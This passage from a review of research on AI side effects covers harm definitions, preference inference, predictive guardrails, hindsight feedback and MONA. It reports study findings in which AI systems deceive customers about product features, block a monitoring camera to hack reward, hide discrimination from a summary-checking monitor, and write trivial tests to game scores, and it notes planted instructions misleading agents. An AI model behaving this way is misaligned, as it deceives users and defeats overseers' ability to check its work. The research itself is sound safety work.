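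They solve this by holding some facts at their actual values while changing the event in question. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

The second objection is that comparing an action with a default action can miss harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action matches it, so the harm counts as zero. Beckers and colleagues therefore use a default *utility* instead, a level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have caused a better one. For example, failing to tip a waiter is harmful in the United States, where waiters count on tips,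 but not in places where nobody expects one.

They apply this to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, when its driver, Bob, needs 10 to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the crash would have. On their definition the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", because doing nothing would have been worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he is right that he could then have swerved safely, the harm was strict. The definition identifies what the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

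Richens and colleagues reply that a default is a point of comparison, not an action they endorse. To find out whether the drug hurt the patient, we should compare it with no drug, whatever the guidelines recommend. For pre-emption, they offer a version of the formula that follows only some causal paths. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, we can ignore the fact that Alice's theft stopped Eve's and count the direct harm to Bob. Beckers and colleagues had already objected that this lets people choose whichever paths give the answer they want.

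Richens and colleagues also argue that their critics' definition implies harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning, and two enemy snipers are watching. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had attempted the rescue. Under the critics' definition, we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. The rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

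The critics' related measure of the amount of harm, as Richens and colleagues present it, compares each outcome with the best one that any available action would have produced. Both drugs have a harm of 0.16 on this measure, because 16 of the 20 patients who die on each drug would have lived under another option. The measure therefore doesn't capture the difference the example is meant to show.

Neither side has a general rule for choosing the default, and both consider this flexibility an advantage. For a designer, it means somebody still has to decide what people are entitled to expect, much as SABench had to specify which changes each user had authorized. Both definitions also require knowing what is good for the person affected, which an AI system would have to learn.

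### Clues in the state of the world

A robot can learn some of this from how people have left their surroundings. Suppose a person lives in the room with the vase and has crossed the room once a day for 30 days. If she didn't care about the vase, she would break it on one crossing in ten, so it would have survived with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. If she does care, it would almost certainly have survived. A robot that initially considered both cases equally likely should be about 96% sure that she cares once it sees the vase intact.

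Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. For a given set of preferences θ, the probability of the state s₀ in which the robot finds the world is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ)

where the sum runs over every history of the person's actions that ends in s₀. The calculation assumes that she usually picks the better action when the difference is large and chooses almost at random when it is small. The algorithm finds the θ that makes the observed state most likely and adds those preferences to the robot's task reward. The table compares the result with a relative reachability penalty.

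| Situation | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the way | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A toy train moves along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| The train needs a battery, which the task reward doesn't mention | Lets the train stop | Supplies the battery |
| A person has been picking apples, and the robot has no task reward | Does not pick apples | Picks apples |
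| A vase stands where the person never walks | Avoids it | Breaks it |

In the last case, the vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot can't infer from its survival whether she did. The penalty doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so it protects the vase anyway, which supports the defenders' reply. The algorithm also avoided this vase when the robot didn't know where the person had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken it.

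People may not want the robot to pick apples unasked either, since it could pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given. The method can also miss preferences that people never had to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the atmosphere. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives an example that suits the method better. If a carpet is still pristine, people have probably been walking around it, so the robot should too.

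The original algorithm needed an exact model of the world, a list of relevant features, and a world small enough that it could consider every possible history. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced considering every history with neural networks that simulate backwards from the observed state. From a single snapshot of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance in roughly that way, though it sometimes fell over. For running, a simpler method that rewarded resemblance to the snapshots often did as well or better. These robot experiments tested skills, not side effects, and the method still assumes that one person's actions produced the observed state.

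### Consideration for other agents

*Be Considerate* changes whose prospects the robot tries to protect. When the agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward

α · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a possible account of how well others could do from that state, P(V) is the probability that V is correct, and α is the weight the agent gives to others.

The researchers tested the idea in a grid world where two agents each have to build a box in a factory with only one key. In one experiment, both agents act at the same time, and the first agent's reward includes a share α of the second agent's reward. The table gives each agent's own scores.

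| Weight α | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent gives almost no weight to the second, it leaves with the key and the second can't build its box. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and spares the second a loss of 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. If the weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which only changes which agent loses points by waiting.

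Putting a high weight on one agent can hurt others. In another test, an agent that put a high weight on a garden's owner gave up 50 points to build a fence around the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. The designer also has to decide whether gains for some can make up for losses to others. When the reward averaged over everyone, the agent moved a shared doll closer to most of the others. When the reward counted only losses, the agent left the doll in place, because moving it would have put it further from one of them.

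*Be Considerate* leaves open where realistic estimates of other agents' prospects would come from. Later work applies the idea to other settings. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) define side effects by how a plan changes what other agents can do, and compute plans that keep these changes small. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend this to changes in what others know or believe. They avoided some of these effects in certain cases, but consider the general problem unsolved.

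### Asking people about selected effects

A robot can also ask the user about side effects, although asking about every possible one would take longer than doing the job by hand. In 2018, Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a way to choose the questions. Their agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it may not, and those it isn't sure it may change. It leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission, and asks only about a few features that could affect its plan.

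It picks the questions that minimize its *maximum regret*, the most it could lose by not asking about something else. Suppose a robot can save 5 minutes by moving a vase or 3 minutes by walking on a carpet, and may ask one question. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed the carpet, which loses 3 minutes. If it asks about the carpet, it could lose the 5 minutes from moving the vase, so it should ask about the vase. In simulations, the algorithm found the best questions much faster than a more exhaustive search, and its questions were better than those of the best existing shortcut.

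The agent can ask only about features that its model includes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) argues that models of open-ended environments are inevitably incomplete, because nobody can specify everything precisely. The user's knowledge is limited too. Somebody who gives a robot permission to put a vase on a conveyor belt may not realize that the vase will fall off the end, so the robot would have to predict this and mention it when asking for permission.

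## Can language models foresee what their actions will lead to?

A robot that asks for permission to put a vase on a conveyor belt should be able to predict that the vase will fall off the end. Language models can often predict the result of their next action, but they are less reliable several actions ahead, and agents don't always make good use of a correct prediction. Much of the evidence comes from tests of *predictive guardrails*, which predict the consequences of a proposed action before the agent carries it out and can send the action back for revision.

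Researchers in this field use "long-term" for the next few actions or the rest of the task, not for months.

### How a predictive guardrail works

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In one example, an agent has to get a project's Python code running. If nobody has asked for a virtual environment (a separate Python setup for one project), the agent may change the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The code then runs, so this looks like a harmless upgrade. But package managers and important services depended on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

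A guardrail that considers only the current screen and the proposed action would probably allow the change. SafePred tries to prevent it in six steps:

1. A language model turns written safety documents into a list of rules. The list also includes a general rule that every action should serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions.
3. For each candidate, a language model acts as the world model. It receives the current screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent actions and the rules.
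4. The world model writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen. It also writes a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it could cause something irreversible.
5. The world model lists the rules that the action would break, and the program converts the list into a risk score.
6. The agent chooses among the candidates whose scores don't exceed a set threshold. If there are none, the world model explains the problem and suggests alternatives. The agent then revises its plan and proposes new actions, up to a maximum number of attempts.

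For the Python project, the short-term prediction might be that the code will run, and the long-term prediction might be that other services will break. The agent could then create a virtual environment instead.

The long-term prediction is a single written judgement, unlike an inaction rollout, which simulates the future step by step. Chen and colleagues avoid step-by-step simulation because they consider it unreliable when the screen can change unexpectedly or an attacker can interfere.

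SafePred tests each candidate action against the risk threshold, not against doing nothing. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a baseline, and doing nothing can itself be judged too risky. In one test, the screen contained a planted instruction to stop working, and the agent decided to give up. The world model gave this decision a risk score of 0.8 because the agent was following the planted instruction and abandoning the user's task. An impact penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline would have been zero for the same decision.

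The threshold also has a drawback because the risk score depends on written rules. If no rule covers a vase, the guardrail may not protect it, even when the world model predicts that the vase will break.

### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agent proposed one action at a time, so the guardrail could accept or reject it but had no alternatives to choose from.

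The researchers tested SafePred on 100 computer tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark of agent safety. In these tasks, the agent may misbehave on its own or encounter planted instructions. Without a guardrail, the agent followed the rules in 87% of the tasks and completed 22%. With SafePred, it followed the rules in 99% and completed 35%. The improvement was larger on WASP, which tests whether instructions planted on websites can mislead an agent. Compliance rose from 55% to 98%, and completion from 63% to 98%. With a guardrail that judged only the current situation, the agent followed the rules in 93% of tasks on both benchmarks but completed fewer tasks than with SafePred.

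The evidence on long-term risks is much weaker. The researchers identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with such risks, which include storing passwords in plain text and writing insecure code. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them in all 44 when given a general instruction to be careful, but then completed only one of the tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations rather than delayed harm.

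SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) on OS-Harm, and runs took about three times as long. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested SafePred on four other benchmarks in *DreamGuard*, which presents a rival guardrail. SafePred detected only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs, and each check took at least seven seconds. These results may understate SafePred's performance because they come from a competitor, but they suggest that its high scores don't carry over easily to other settings.

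### Optional and enforced predictions

A guardrail can fail because its predictions are wrong or because the agent doesn't use them well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, investigate both possibilities. They gave agents three levels of access to predictions:

- **No prediction:** the agent relies on its own judgement.
- **Optional prediction:** the agent can ask a world model about an action, then do as it likes.
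- **Enforced prediction:** a guardrail similar to SafePred checks proposed actions and blocks those it considers too risky.

In the main tests, the same language model served as both agent and world model. The table shows results for digital office work, where rules limit what the agents may access and share. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional | Safety, enforced | Completion, no prediction | Completion, enforced |
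|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforcement raised the safety score of all four models, though GLM and GPT-5.6 Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be partly due to chance, since Qwen's safety score without predictions ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of runs with no change to the agent.

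Optional predictions from a world model lowered the safety score for two models and raised it for the other two. The agents consulted the world model in only 25% to 47% of runs. After a consultation, they changed their next action about 90% of the time, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

Enforcement had mixed effects in simulated household tasks. The share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM. It fell by less than two points for the other two models, but differences that small mean little. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate was 5.5 points lower when the optional world model was available, even though it never used it in these tasks, so the predictions can't have caused that drop.

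Enforced prediction used about 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction in the office tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. It raised Qwen's safety score by 8 points when Qwen made its own predictions, but by only about 3 or 4 when Gemini or DeepSeek V4 Flash made them.

### Predicting several actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues also compared seven models' predictions with recorded runs. The models predicted whether the current action would break a rule and whether particular later actions would. The forecasts covered up to six actions in the office tasks and three in the household tasks, including the current action.

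Several models missed many more risks after the first action, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high despite such failures because most actions are safe. If 10 out of 100 actions are risky, a model that calls all 100 safe is 90% accurate but detects none of the risks.

The decline wasn't steady, and some models improved again at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model designed to predict how an agent's environment will change, was comparatively consistent at detecting risks when it judged a later action directly. Simulating each intervening step didn't reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B, simulation was more accurate than direct judgement at the sixth action but detected fewer of the risks.

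These forecasts test whether a model can guess what an agent will do next, which is slightly different from predicting the delayed effects of an action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, and then publishes a version that contains personal details. Reading the report comes before the violation but doesn't cause it, so to predict the violation, a model has to guess that the agent will go on to publish those details.

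The vase on the conveyor belt presents the opposite problem, because the robot may be doing something harmless when the vase falls, and this method could label that step safe. The results therefore show more about how well models predict an agent's later behavior than how well they trace the later effects of a single action.

### What happens when the predictions are altered

To test whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered them before the agent and the part of the guardrail that blocks actions received them. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks.

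| Prediction | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Enforced, unaltered | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Enforced, with unrelated text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Enforced, with safe and risky swapped | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Safety scores for guardrails mean little without completion scores. When the researchers swapped the world model's "safe" and "risky" labels, the guardrail blocked the actions that the model had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky. This produced the highest safety score in the table, although it should have made an agent more dangerous. The score was probably high because most proposed actions were safe, so the guardrail blocked nearly everything and left the agent few chances to break rules. This is the inaction trap that Li and Shi described. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety in the same test, with a completion score of 4.7.

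The test with unrelated text is limited because it changed only the explanation. The researchers replaced the explanation with text such as a remark about the number of folders in the workspace, but they kept the world model's classification of the action as risky or not, so the guardrail could still block the right actions. For Qwen, the explanation seems to have mattered mainly for finding another way to finish the task, while for Gemini, unrelated text lowered both scores.

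A correct warning can fail to prevent harm, as one run of a household task shows. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time, the world model mentioned the live strip but gave a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed the action. The run failed its safety check.

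An agent can also stop its own checks after a reassuring prediction. One agent was about to file a compliance report and consulted the world model because the filing was irreversible. The world model detected no private data in the report and gave a risk score of zero, so the agent filed it. The benchmark still recorded a violation, under a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

### Agents that have an accurate simulator

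Better predictions may not help an agent that cannot use them well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 an exact copy of their environment to use as a simulator. The tasks included finding a way across a frozen lake, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in Sokoban. Before acting, a model could try any action in the copy and see the true result.

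GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of runs, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them. Access to the simulator lowered the average success rates of six models, with Maverick's falling from 35% to 27%. GPT-5's average rose by one percentage point. In Sokoban, where a wrong push can be permanent, its success rate rose from 6% to 14%. When the researchers required the models to simulate each action before taking it, average performance fell further on every type of task.

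Some models repeatedly simulated and replanned without making progress, and others misread the simulator's output. Models also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess, so Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several options and choosing between them. Runs with more simulations were less successful, but the simulations may not have caused the failures, since models may run more of them when they are struggling.

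These models are now old, and a few had very low success rates even without the simulator. But newer models also rarely consult a world model. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, the four models used the optional predictions in at most 16% of runs.

### Imagining the result of an action

An agent can also imagine the results of its actions without using a separate simulator. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested whether a model learns anything new this way. Their agents worked in a text-based household, where a planning program could calculate which action was best. For each possible action, a model wrote down what it expected to see next, then rated the action from 1 to 9.

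In one case, an agent needed to examine a CD under a lamp and was already standing at the bin that held the CD. Llama 3.1 8B rated picking up the CD, the correct action, at 7.34 and going to the bin at 6.82. The model then predicted that going to the bin would mean the agent arrived and found the CD there, which raised that action's rating to 7.47, above the rating for picking up the CD. When the researchers supplied the true result, that nothing happens, the rating fell to 5.04.

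Across 1,590 decisions, true results raised the three studied models' share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while the models' own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points. Whether an action was possible at all mattered most. Llama described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. The two larger models were better at spotting impossible actions, but mostly when they already rated those actions lowest.

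The results were different over whole tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 81% of them when it rated actions without imagining their results and 90% when it imagined them first. It did no better when given the true results instead (89%), even though about two-thirds of the objects it had imagined finding weren't there. A note listing what the model had last seen in each place raised its success rate to 87%. Chen and Chen conclude that imagining a result helps mainly because, when the model has to choose, it is reminded of what it already knows.

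Zhang found something similar in the time-travel stories, where reading a record can make a later change impossible. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of the harmful reads by Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A general reminder on every record worked as well as specific notes about what reading each record would rule out.

A reminder can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. The agent that deleted 48,000 files seems to have believed that its script would affect only the old mirror, so it would probably have predicted the same thing if it had imagined the result first. A more knowledgeable model can help in such cases. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's share of correct choices by 5 percentage points, while Llama's predictions lowered Qwen's share by 3.3 points. All these tests involved predicting only one action ahead, and they measured progress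 on the task, not side effects.

### Models trained to forecast risk

The strongest evidence that language models can foresee the effects of actions comes from specially trained guardrails. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of risk its guardrail is meant to catch. An agent sets up a graphics program that depends on a certain version of the computer's graphics driver. Later, it plans to update the driver for a different task, which would stop the program from working. To foresee this, a guardrail has to connect the planned update with the earlier setup.

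Xiong and colleagues trained a model on about 75,000 examples from simulated runs. For each example, the model wrote a forecast of what would happen, then judged whether the run was safe. Training rewarded the forecast both for matching what happened next and for leading to a correct judgement. The table shows how often unsafe behaviour got past the guardrail, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Version of the guardrail | Unsafe behaviour that got through |
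|---|---|
| Full version | 7.2% |
| No forecast before the judgement | 12.3% |
| No training in forecasting | 14.9% |
| True future supplied in place of the forecast | 5.2% |

The content of the forecasts clearly mattered here. This is consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, because their agents had no special training in using predictions. The benefit depended on learning forecasting and judgement together, since 25% of the unsafe behaviour got through when Xiong and colleagues trained the two separately.

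The guardrail was much weaker when it had to predict unsafe behaviour early. When it saw only the first quarter of a run, it missed 28% of the unsafe behaviour. On LPS-Bench, which tests planning over many steps, it missed 50%, compared with 7.5% when it saw everything up to the proposed action. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that 13 models had difficulty with harmless but ambiguous requests, and that adding safety instructions to the prompt brought only limited gains.

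DreamGuard, the rival to SafePred, uses a small neural network rather than describing the future in words. The network keeps a running summary of the agent's actions and learns which patterns tend to come before harm. For example, an agent may find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder, and later create a public link to it. The early steps look routine, but the network learns to raise its risk score as the agent approaches a dangerous action.

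On a benchmark of gradually developing risks, DreamGuard intervened before the first dangerous action in 96% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised a false alarm in 4% of safe runs, and each check took about 0.03 seconds. However, Lin and colleagues had trained it on other runs from the same benchmark, and the percentages suggest that the test included only about 27 unsafe runs. On a benchmark of security risks that it hadn't been trained on, it intervened before the first dangerous action in 35% of unsafe runs. Many of those dangers arise suddenly, which leaves less time for a warning.

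Language models can also be trained specifically to predict side effects. *Software World Models* (2026) describes a model that learns from the recorded results of software changes to predict which other components a new change will affect. An agent could use such a forecast to anticipate the damage from a driver update, even if nobody had written a rule against the update.

### Trying the action on a copy

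A guardrail can sometimes run an action on a copy of the system instead of predicting its effects. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the office tasks. Gemini's safety score was 82.4, up from 72.2 with predictions, while Qwen and GLM scored about the same either way. The copy shows only the immediate result of one action, so it would show an intact vase on the conveyor belt.

Real results are most useful when they are easy to obtain and the effect is immediate. *MongoBench* (2026) tested whether four current models could predict which records a database query would match. All four made mistakes on queries that combined several common pitfalls. The paper recommends running the query on the database engine and using the result unchanged. This can still fail, because a model may alter the query without reporting it when sending it to the engine, and the result is then for a different query.

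The copy also has to be completely separate from the original. The old mirror that Claude Code set out to delete was a copy of the project, but its junctions still pointed to the live files.

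## Should the system or its judges look ahead?

A predictive guardrail checks an agent's actions one at a time, after training has shaped what the agent tends to propose. Developers can also change the training itself. They could reward the system for long-term outcomes, or keep its training short-sighted and leave the forecasting to the people who approve its actions.

Suppose the box-fetching robot puts the vase on the conveyor belt. If it trains on long-run results, it loses points when the vase falls off the end. If its training is short-sighted, it loses points only if a judge foresees the fall and marks the action down at once.

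### Ratings that come too early

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare or rate a system's responses, and developers train the system to produce responses that get high ratings. The raters usually judge a response before anyone has acted on its advice.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such a rating depends partly on a forecast. Someone who asks which television to buy rates the answer partly by how good they expect the television to be, and that expectation comes from the answer. A chatbot can therefore raise its ratings by making people optimistic, whether or not its advice is good.

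The test takes place in a simulated shop, where a chatbot helps customers choose between three products. The chatbot can see each product's listing, which covers eight features but leaves some unspecified. Customers can't see the features and have to ask about them. Each customer has one firm requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. A language model plays the customer, who talks to the chatbot and then buys one product or none.

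The researchers scored how well each customer really did:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

Suppose two televisions with 8K screens cost $1,438 and $1,860, and one without costs $1,010. Buying the first scores 1, the second 0.77 and the third −1.

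The table gives results for a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| What the chatbot trained on | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a much weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction was near the top of the scale, but on average customers would have been better off buying nothing. Over the course of training, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

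### Showing judges the outcome first

The second and third rows come from *hindsight simulation*, which adds a step before the evaluator gives a rating. After the simulated customer makes a decision, another language model simulates what happens next. For example, the television arrives and turns out not to have an 8K screen.

Liang and colleagues also tried their chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios and a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Everyone rated their chatbot twice, from 1 to 5. Before the second rating, buyers found out whether the product met their requirement, and afterwards they could return it.

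| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The study was simple, however, in that participants chose their questions from a short menu, the replies were written in advance, and the purchases were hypothetical.

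### When the simulator is wrong

Simulated outcomes will often be inaccurate. According to Liang and colleagues, this need not give the chatbot an incentive to mislead anyone, because the simulator is not given the conversation. The chatbot's words can therefore change what the customer expects, but not how the simulator predicts outcomes.

Suppose the simulator judges a screen correctly 80% of the time. Customers then get a good simulated outcome 80% of the time if they buy an 8K television and 20% of the time if they buy one without 8K. Lying about a television changes neither figure, so the chatbot does better by directing customers to a suitable one. Even the weaker simulator in the first table, which was the same small model that the chatbot was built on, brought true utility above zero.

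This argument works best for random errors, because the chatbot can learn to exploit consistent ones even if it can't influence them. If the simulator wrongly treated every expensive television as 8K, the chatbot could earn good ratings by steering customers towards expensive ones, and false claims about their screens would help it do so.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N steps of accurate hindsight, the measured difference in value between two systems is wrong by at most

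γᴺ⁺¹R / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward on one step. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the largest possible error is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and about 0.05 with 50.

An evaluator who sees the outcome accurately can still miss a loss if they never learn about the alternatives. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer got a suitable dishwasher, but the purchase scores only 0.81 for true utility. The evaluators in this version learned only about the product the customer bought. Showing them the features of all three products would have revealed that the cheaper model also qualified.

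The shop also leaves out everyone except the customer. To discourage the robot from breaking somebody else's vase, the simulation would have to include the vase, and the evaluator would have to care about it.

### Simulating the effects of advice on society

Advice about public policy or business can affect many people who never took part in the conversation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, use a language model to simulate these wider effects:

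1. The model lists events that could follow if somebody acted on a response, then events that could follow from those, and so on.
2. It labels each event with a likelihood, a severity and a timescale of days, months or years.
3. It picks out the groups of people whom the most important events would affect, and describes each group's likely concerns.
4. The system that gave the advice uses these descriptions to write a better response.

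Developers can then train the system to prefer the improved responses, so that it doesn't have to run the simulation every time.

The researchers also wrote 100 test prompts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts look harmless, but acting on the answers could cause harm that isn't obvious. The simulation improved accuracy at recognizing these prompts by more than 20%. But people had checked the prompts with the help of consequences drafted by a language model, which may favour a method that also drafts consequences.

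GPT-4o compared the simulation's responses with those from other methods on three existing safety benchmarks. The strongest competitor was usually a debate between several copies of the model. With a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an older open model, the simulation won 92%, 76% and 54% of these comparisons. With GPT-4o mini, it won 99%, 61% and 50%.

These benchmarks reveal little about long-term foresight, because many of the requests are openly harmful. A model doesn't need to simulate years of social change to refuse one user's question about how long a getaway driver should wait during a robbery. The Vicuna model was also an "uncensored" version, so it had plenty of room to improve. Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini gained less on one benchmark because better training had already taught it more about consequences. If so, today's models might gain even less.

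The simulated chains also contain mistakes, and 71.6% of those the researchers catalogued were causal, such as an event that wouldn't follow from the one before it. And the method simulates only what happens when somebody takes the advice. Without a second simulation in which nobody does, it can't separate the effects of the advice from events that would have happened anyway.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

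*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the judges do the forecasting instead. The method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would reject if they understood it.

An agent with ordinary training maximizes its reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. MONA replaces the value of the next state with a judge's approval, so the agent maximizes

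r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A(s, a) is the judge's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent's future rewards get no weight, as if its discount factor were 0. The judge may think as far ahead as they like, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

The researchers tested this in a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. It can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first as well. The second box earns as much as 100 steps lose, so the trick always increases the agent's total reward if there is time to finish it.

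*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final results, using the original researchers' data. The agent with ordinary training used the trick 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and the judge gives it no approval because it doesn't help with the intended task.

This was an easy case for MONA because the judge was ideal. The researchers calculated its approval from a perfect solution to the task the designers really intended.

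### Plans that people cannot check

The argument against training on long-run outcomes is that it teaches the system whatever leads to a good score, including plans that nobody recognizes as bad. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application after seeing only its own summary.

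The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than that. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, then base its decision on the tone. Another language model checked the summaries for references to nationality and almost never flagged any. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

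Next, the researchers had a separate, fixed model read the summary and make the loan decision, and the judge's approval of the summary now depended on the result. The hidden signals came back, even though the training was still short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the kind that Liang and colleagues use. They would rather have judges predict whether an action is a good idea, and use other methods to help judges notice bad actions.

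Training on outcomes is only as safe as the measure of a good outcome, as the shop and the loan office show. In the shop, the final measure was sound, since customers want a television that meets their requirement. Their early forecasts were easy to manipulate, so replacing them with hindsight gave a better measure. In the loan office, the final measure itself rewarded discrimination, so training with hindsight reproduced that fault in the summary.

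The chatbot also had little chance to plan far ahead in the shop, because each case was a short conversation followed by one purchase. The simulated customer was a fixed model, and over a longer exchange a chatbot might learn to nudge it in ways the simulated outcome wouldn't reveal.

### What short-sighted training costs

MONA rules out good surprises along with bad ones. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. A judge would probably not have approved it beforehand, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

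The loss in performance depends on how good the judge is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true long-run value of acting perfectly from then on, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the approval reflects how well a human expert would do from then on, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

When the score is faulty, a model that scores lower can also do better work. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times, and then code that passed that test without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less reward during training, but its code did better on proper tests that neither model had seen.

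Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect developers to notice and correct those systems' tricks. They think it may become necessary once systems find strategies that people can't detect. This makes MONA hard to justify commercially, since a developer would have to accept visibly worse performance to prevent a problem that nobody can see.

### When the judges lack foresight

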